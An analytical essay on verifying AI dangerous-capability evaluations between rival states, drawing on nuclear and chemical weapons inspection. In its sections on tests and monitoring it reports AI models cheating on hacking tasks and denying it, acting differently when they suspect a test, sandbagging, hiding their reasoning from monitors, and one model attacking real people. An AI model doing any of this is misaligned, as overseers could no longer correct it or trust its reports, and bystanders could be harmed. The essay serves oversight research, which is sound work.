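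In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detectors behind them record lower counts, and the pattern of counts would otherwise reveal the design. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads each detector with the number of counts that a genuine warhead would block. Suppose a detector would record 1,200 counts with nothing in the way and 700 behind a certain part of the warhead. The owner preloads it with 500. After the inspection every detector reads about 1,200, as it would with no warhead there. *ZKPs* (2020) compares this to adding a positive image to its negative, which leaves a flat grey.

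The owner might try to pass off a fake by preloading the detectors to match it. To prevent this, the inspector has at least one reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps taken from a missile that the inspector chose. The owner supplies a preloaded set of detectors for every object, including the reference, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. Suppose the owner presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, with nine sets of detectors to match the fakes. The genuine set has a 1 in 10 chance of landing on the reference. If a mismatched object also has a 10% chance of passing, the owner escapes with a probability of

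0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Repeating the test once with fresh detectors would reduce this to about 4%. A fake also leaves a visible pattern in the detectors, so an owner who cheats risks revealing secret information.

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea at Princeton with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. Their detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, which avoids hackable electronics. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat reading, apart from ordinary random variation. The detectors clearly revealed three altered arrangements, including one with a single steel cube missing. The result was less clear when the researchers replaced one steel cube with aluminium, since chance alone would produce a difference that large 1.3% of the time. They recommended a stricter threshold or more repetitions for such small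 changes, and further tests with nuclear materials.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes another version that uses slower neutrons to examine a warhead's nuclear material. Computer simulations suggested that it could compare a hollow sphere with an authenticated one without revealing much about its shape or composition, but the researchers had not yet built it.

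### Instruments that report only what is on a list

Chemical weapons inspectors have to protect commercial secrets, since a factory sample may contain a valuable product unrelated to weapons. They carry instruments that separate a sample into its components and identify each one. In a restricted mode, the software compares the components with an agreed library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports only the matches, so the inspectors don't see what else is in the sample.

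A sealed AI test could work in a similar way. The parties would agree on a list of dangerous steps, and a program would report how many of the model's answers contained one. But the program would miss a method the model had just invented, just as the chemical instrument can't report a new weapon that isn't in its library. The list would also be hazardous itself, because it would show readers which steps matter.

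Scher describes how the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and examine a facility's records, in addition to using instruments. Any member state can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, though no state has ever used this right. If the laboratory had brought the wrong model to the sealed room, similar powers would help an AI inspector more than an instrument would, since several employees would probably know about it.

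### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The warhead method shows that two objects match, which is useful evidence only because the inspector already trusts the reference warhead and can choose it from a deployed missile. A rerun of the biology test can partly copy this method by comparing the model in the room with the published commitment, but that commitment came from the laboratory. If the laboratory committed to a weakened model, the inspector would find a perfect match and still reach the wrong conclusion.

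Nobody has a genuine example to compare with a new finding. If a laboratory says its model has discovered a better way to make a virus spread, the inspector has to judge whether the method works. That requires an expert opinion or an experiment, and the experiment might create the danger that the agreement is meant to prevent.

Philippe and colleagues could also avoid electronics, which made both tampering and spying much harder. An AI model needs electronics to run, so a sealed AI test is closer to an information barrier than to their row of gel tubes. Rerunning the test also makes the model write dangerous answers again, even if the machine erases them afterwards, whereas scanning a warhead doesn't create another one.

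### What people remember and who keeps the materials

Some inspections would still need a person to read the answers, such as when the laboratory disputes the marking program's score for a free-form protocol. Governments normally limit such access to people with security clearances. Scher notes that cleared employees of American contractors must complete training on insider threats, and that the CIA and NSA require polygraph tests for all personnel, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

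A security clearance shows only that one government trusts the inspector. An American inspector's clearance would do little to reassure China if China feared that the inspector would report a Chinese discovery to Washington. Under the draft agreement, inspectors from the technical body would even have a duty to pass on what they learned, so the parties would have to write an exception for hazardous methods.

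Scher suggests secured workplaces that ban personal devices, but inspectors would still remember what they had read. Scher and Thiergart mention inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country, but this mostly delays a leak, since the inspectors eventually go home. Choosing who should read the answers is also difficult. A specialist in dangerous viruses may already know most of what the answers contain, but can recognise and remember the one new idea that matters. A non-specialist would remember less, but might be unable to tell whether the answer was right.

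The parties can reduce the risk by dividing the work among inspectors. One could examine the testing program, another could confirm the model's identity, and a third could read a single disputed answer without knowing which project it came from. Scher and Thiergart also propose an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two sides would build together. It would conduct the whole inspection, including further training of the model, and report only the result. In 2024 they thought such systems might be one to four years away. The parties would still have to make sure that neither side had planted hidden instructions in the bot and that the model under test could not manipulate it.

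After the rerun, the sealed machine contains secrets from both sides (the laboratory's weights, the inspector's questions and the new answers), so neither should take it away. If both accept the result, they can erase the machine and destroy its drives together. The laboratory keeps its original model, and the inspector keeps only the score, the program and the published commitments. If they disagree, they can encrypt the answers under a split key and lock the drives in a jointly guarded room until an agreed date. The inspector should then prepare different questions for the next visit, because the laboratory may have learned something about the old ones despite the seal.

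## What a genuine record does not show

Suppose the laboratory's biology result passes every check. The committed model wrote the 10,000 transcripts, the grading is correct, and a sealed rerun gives almost the same score. The other signatories then know how one model performed on one test with one set of prompts. They could still misjudge what the model can do if the test missed the ability, the laboratory elicited it poorly, or the model behaved differently during testing. They could also misjudge why the laboratory did the work, or whether it held back a better model.

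### Tests that miss the ability

Evaluators cannot safely have an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they measure something easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of checking whether a model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe with respect to that risk, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. On this view, the laboratory's 62% is weak evidence of danger, and a score near zero would have been more informative. But, as with the easy test that McCaslin and colleagues describe, the argument holds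 only if the test is easier than the real task and the model performs as well as it can. A test that allows one reply per question and no tools may be harder in some ways than real use, where a user can explain what went wrong and ask again.

High scores can mislead too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file can get the same score as one that does the hacking, and both transcripts would be authentic. The sealed program should therefore report such answers separately, along with refusals.

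Tests also go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. A test that was demanding when governments wrote it into an agreement could soon become so easy that it no longer distinguishes one model from another.

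### How much elicitation changes a score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied what happens when models get larger token budgets and several chances to resubmit an answer. The researchers used one simple set of tools throughout. They warn that tailored tools and more effort can substantially change a model's score on the same test, so they treat their results as a lower bound. On the HealthBench test, extra computation helped little, and they could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, the tools were unsuitable, or the automated marker could no longer detect improvements. An inspector who sees a score stay flat as computation increases would face the same uncertainty.

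Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase the chance of success. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. This helps a hacker, who can quickly try out each exploit, much more than someone who has to test each virus protocol in a laboratory.

Further training can add more. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), it closed between 25% and 39% of the gap between four open models and a stronger one on hazardous tasks. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), however, researchers tried to recover abilities from models that had been deliberately made to underperform, and ordinary fine-tuning on only a few examples gave widely different results from one run to the next. One failed attempt to bring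 out an ability is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

An inspector could test the laboratory's elicitation by giving an independent team a small budget and access to the model in the sealed room. If that team beat the reported score with a tenth of the laboratory's effort, the other signatories should distrust the score, even if the laboratory reported it honestly.

### Models that suspect a test

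AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Unlike the biology test, which measures what a model can do, an alignment evaluation examines what it chooses to do. The model's suspicion was also correct, and the figure doesn't show that the model acted on it. It would help to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, because if it always does, it can't use that suspicion to behave well only when tested.

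Anthropic has looked for signs that models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores how strongly that activity connects awareness of a test to a particular choice. The connection was strong in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

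Other researchers have measured the effect on behaviour, with mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only under observation would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

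peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a quick and tentative experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at the purpose of the test, which may be why it worked when OpenAI's bare announcement did not.

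These experiments concern safe behaviour and cheating, so they don't show that models deliberately fail tests of dangerous knowledge. But a model could fail such a test without trying to deceive. If it treated the biology test as a check on whether it refuses dangerous requests, it might answer vaguely, and the laboratory would report a low score in good faith. The inspector should therefore ask what kind of test the model treated it as.

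A model can also be more dangerous when it suspects that its targets are simulated. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in replications the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

Chinese models have this problem too, which matters for an agreement with China. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

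An authentic transcript may omit the reasoning that an inspector most wants to see, and transcripts are becoming a less reliable way to find out what a model was thinking. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's study, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest problems it solved this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that the best earlier model solved would take the student about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when asked, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

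Specialists disagree about how much any of these tests prove. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews, reports disagreement over whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving give meaningful evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger, and the models more often aware of being tested, than the company believes.

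### A better model in reserve

A commitment stops the laboratory from swapping models after the test begins, but the laboratory still chooses which model to submit. It could pick an older version or one with heavy safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of Fable for hazardous capabilities would partly measure those safeguards.

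Outside testers often see a model late or not at all. Until recently, they often tested only the final version shortly before release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time the company had left AISI out, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

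The laboratory could agree to list every saved version of its models above a certain size and let the inspector choose among them. The inspector should also ask which model the laboratory's own engineers use, since they have little reason to work with an inferior one. But a model missing from the list would be as hard to find as an unrecorded run.

### Why nobody can set an upper limit

Except for cheating by the model, these problems usually make a model look weaker than it is. An upper limit on its ability would have to account for prompts, tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet, and for the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed.

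A model that fails every test attempt may still succeed later, even if the prompts and tools stay the same and the model was performing at its full ability. If it fails *n* independent attempts, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 failures, the rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, another 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

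Some proposed rules still need an upper limit on a model's capability. Scher suggests that an agreement might require new models to score below a threshold on tests of AI research, but concedes that such scores can only show that further investigation is needed. The proposal would also limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data. The data limit may be more reliable than the test threshold, because a model can't fake its training history. But it wouldn't be conclusive either, since a model may get the missing material from a prompt or a web search.

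The usual reply is that decision-makers can allow for the uncertainty. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. Developers already set such margins, measured in months of progress or additional computing power, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

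Suppose an agreement prohibits any model that could score 80% on the biology test. The laboratory's model scores 62%, and the strongest known model scores 95%. Further training that closed 39% of that gap would raise the laboratory's model to about 75%, so it would be permitted. A model that started at 72% would reach 81% and be prohibited. This is a sensible way to allow for weak elicitation, but the 39% comes from older models and a few tasks, and no margin of this kind covers a model that is hiding most of its ability.

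Careful evaluators state how uncertain their conclusions are. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. It had worked through the ordinary programming interface and relied partly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

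Deeper access does not remove the doubt. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had far more internal information, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers could not form their own view.

AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A claim that a model is safe is therefore a judgement based on scores, margins, safeguards and training records. Inspectors can verify each of these, but two honest governments could still disagree about whether the model is safe. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the security and authenticity problems.

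### When an honest record describes prohibited work

A complete and truthful record may still describe a violation, since strong elicitation can improve a model or produce a banned training method. Inspectors can't observe motives, but they can look for signs that an evaluation served another purpose.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
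| More computing than the test needed | The laboratory may be checking that a new method works at scale | The test imitates a wealthy attacker, or several runs failed | A registered budget and a log of each run |
| Weights kept after the test | The model could become a product or the starting point for one | The inspector needs the model for a rerun | A split encryption key and a date for deletion |
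| A large number of training steps | The model may be learning new skills | Short training gives erratic results, so a careful team trains longer and repeats it | Scores from each stage of training |
| The same method in later products | The evaluation may have paid for product research | The method was already public, or it repairs a fault that the test found | A dated description of the method |

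As Barnett's figures show, low computing use does not prove that a laboratory is innocent, but high use is more informative. Scher notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a laboratory trying to improve its best models would eventually need large experiments.

The number of training steps may help to distinguish teaching from elicitation. A dozen examples that raise a score from 10% to 60% have probably uncovered an existing ability, whereas a slow climb over a million examples looks like learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines this difference and works through the definitions in toy models. Inspectors don't yet have a tested threshold for the number of steps.

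Reuse in products is probably the strongest sign, because it shows that the laboratory benefited from the work. Scher proposes checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. This could catch a method when the laboratory used it at scale, even if nobody had noticed its discovery. But this evidence may arrive months after the test, and a laboratory could still use the method on unmonitored chips.

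All four signs together would justify an inspection, but they would not be enough proof for an accusation. Suppose 5% of exempt evaluations are a cover for banned work, and each sign is twice as common among those as among honest ones. If the signs were independent, an evaluation that showed all four would have about a 46% chance of being a cover. The chance would be lower because the signs tend to occur together, since a big training run uses more computing power and produces weights that are expensive to discard.

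The parties could avoid much of the argument about motive by setting rules for what happens after the test. Whatever its reasons for testing, the laboratory would destroy the specially trained weights by an agreed date and keep the elicitation methods out of its products. The rules would need an exception for repairing safeguards, because finding faults to repair is one of the main reasons to run these tests.

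### When deterrence is enough

Defenders of these checks can reply that they are good enough, even if inconclusive, when they make cheating difficult and likely to be discovered. Scher points out that people and companies obey laws partly because they fear detection and punishment. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative. One of the cheaper proposals would have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way. This would make several people answerable for a false statement, though it wouldn't stop a highly competent violator.

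Deterrence is probably enough for claims about a laboratory's conduct, especially conduct it would have to repeat. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing each violation, a laboratory that breaks the rules ten times has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. Deterrence would suit claims that the laboratory tested the named model, kept to its budget, destroyed the weights and left the method out of its products. It is weaker when a single violation brings a permanent gain, because nobody can make a laboratory forget a better training method. It is also weaker against a state that can absorb the penalty.

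Deterrence is much less effective when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The threat of a penalty can't make a laboratory correct a mistake it hasn't noticed, and it may have no effect on a model that is underperforming. If the agreement punished only false statements, the laboratory could protect itself by testing with little effort and truthfully reporting that it had found nothing. The agreement would have to require a minimum effort and give outsiders a reason to look harder, for example by paying a bounty to any vetted team that beats the laboratory's score inside the sealed room.
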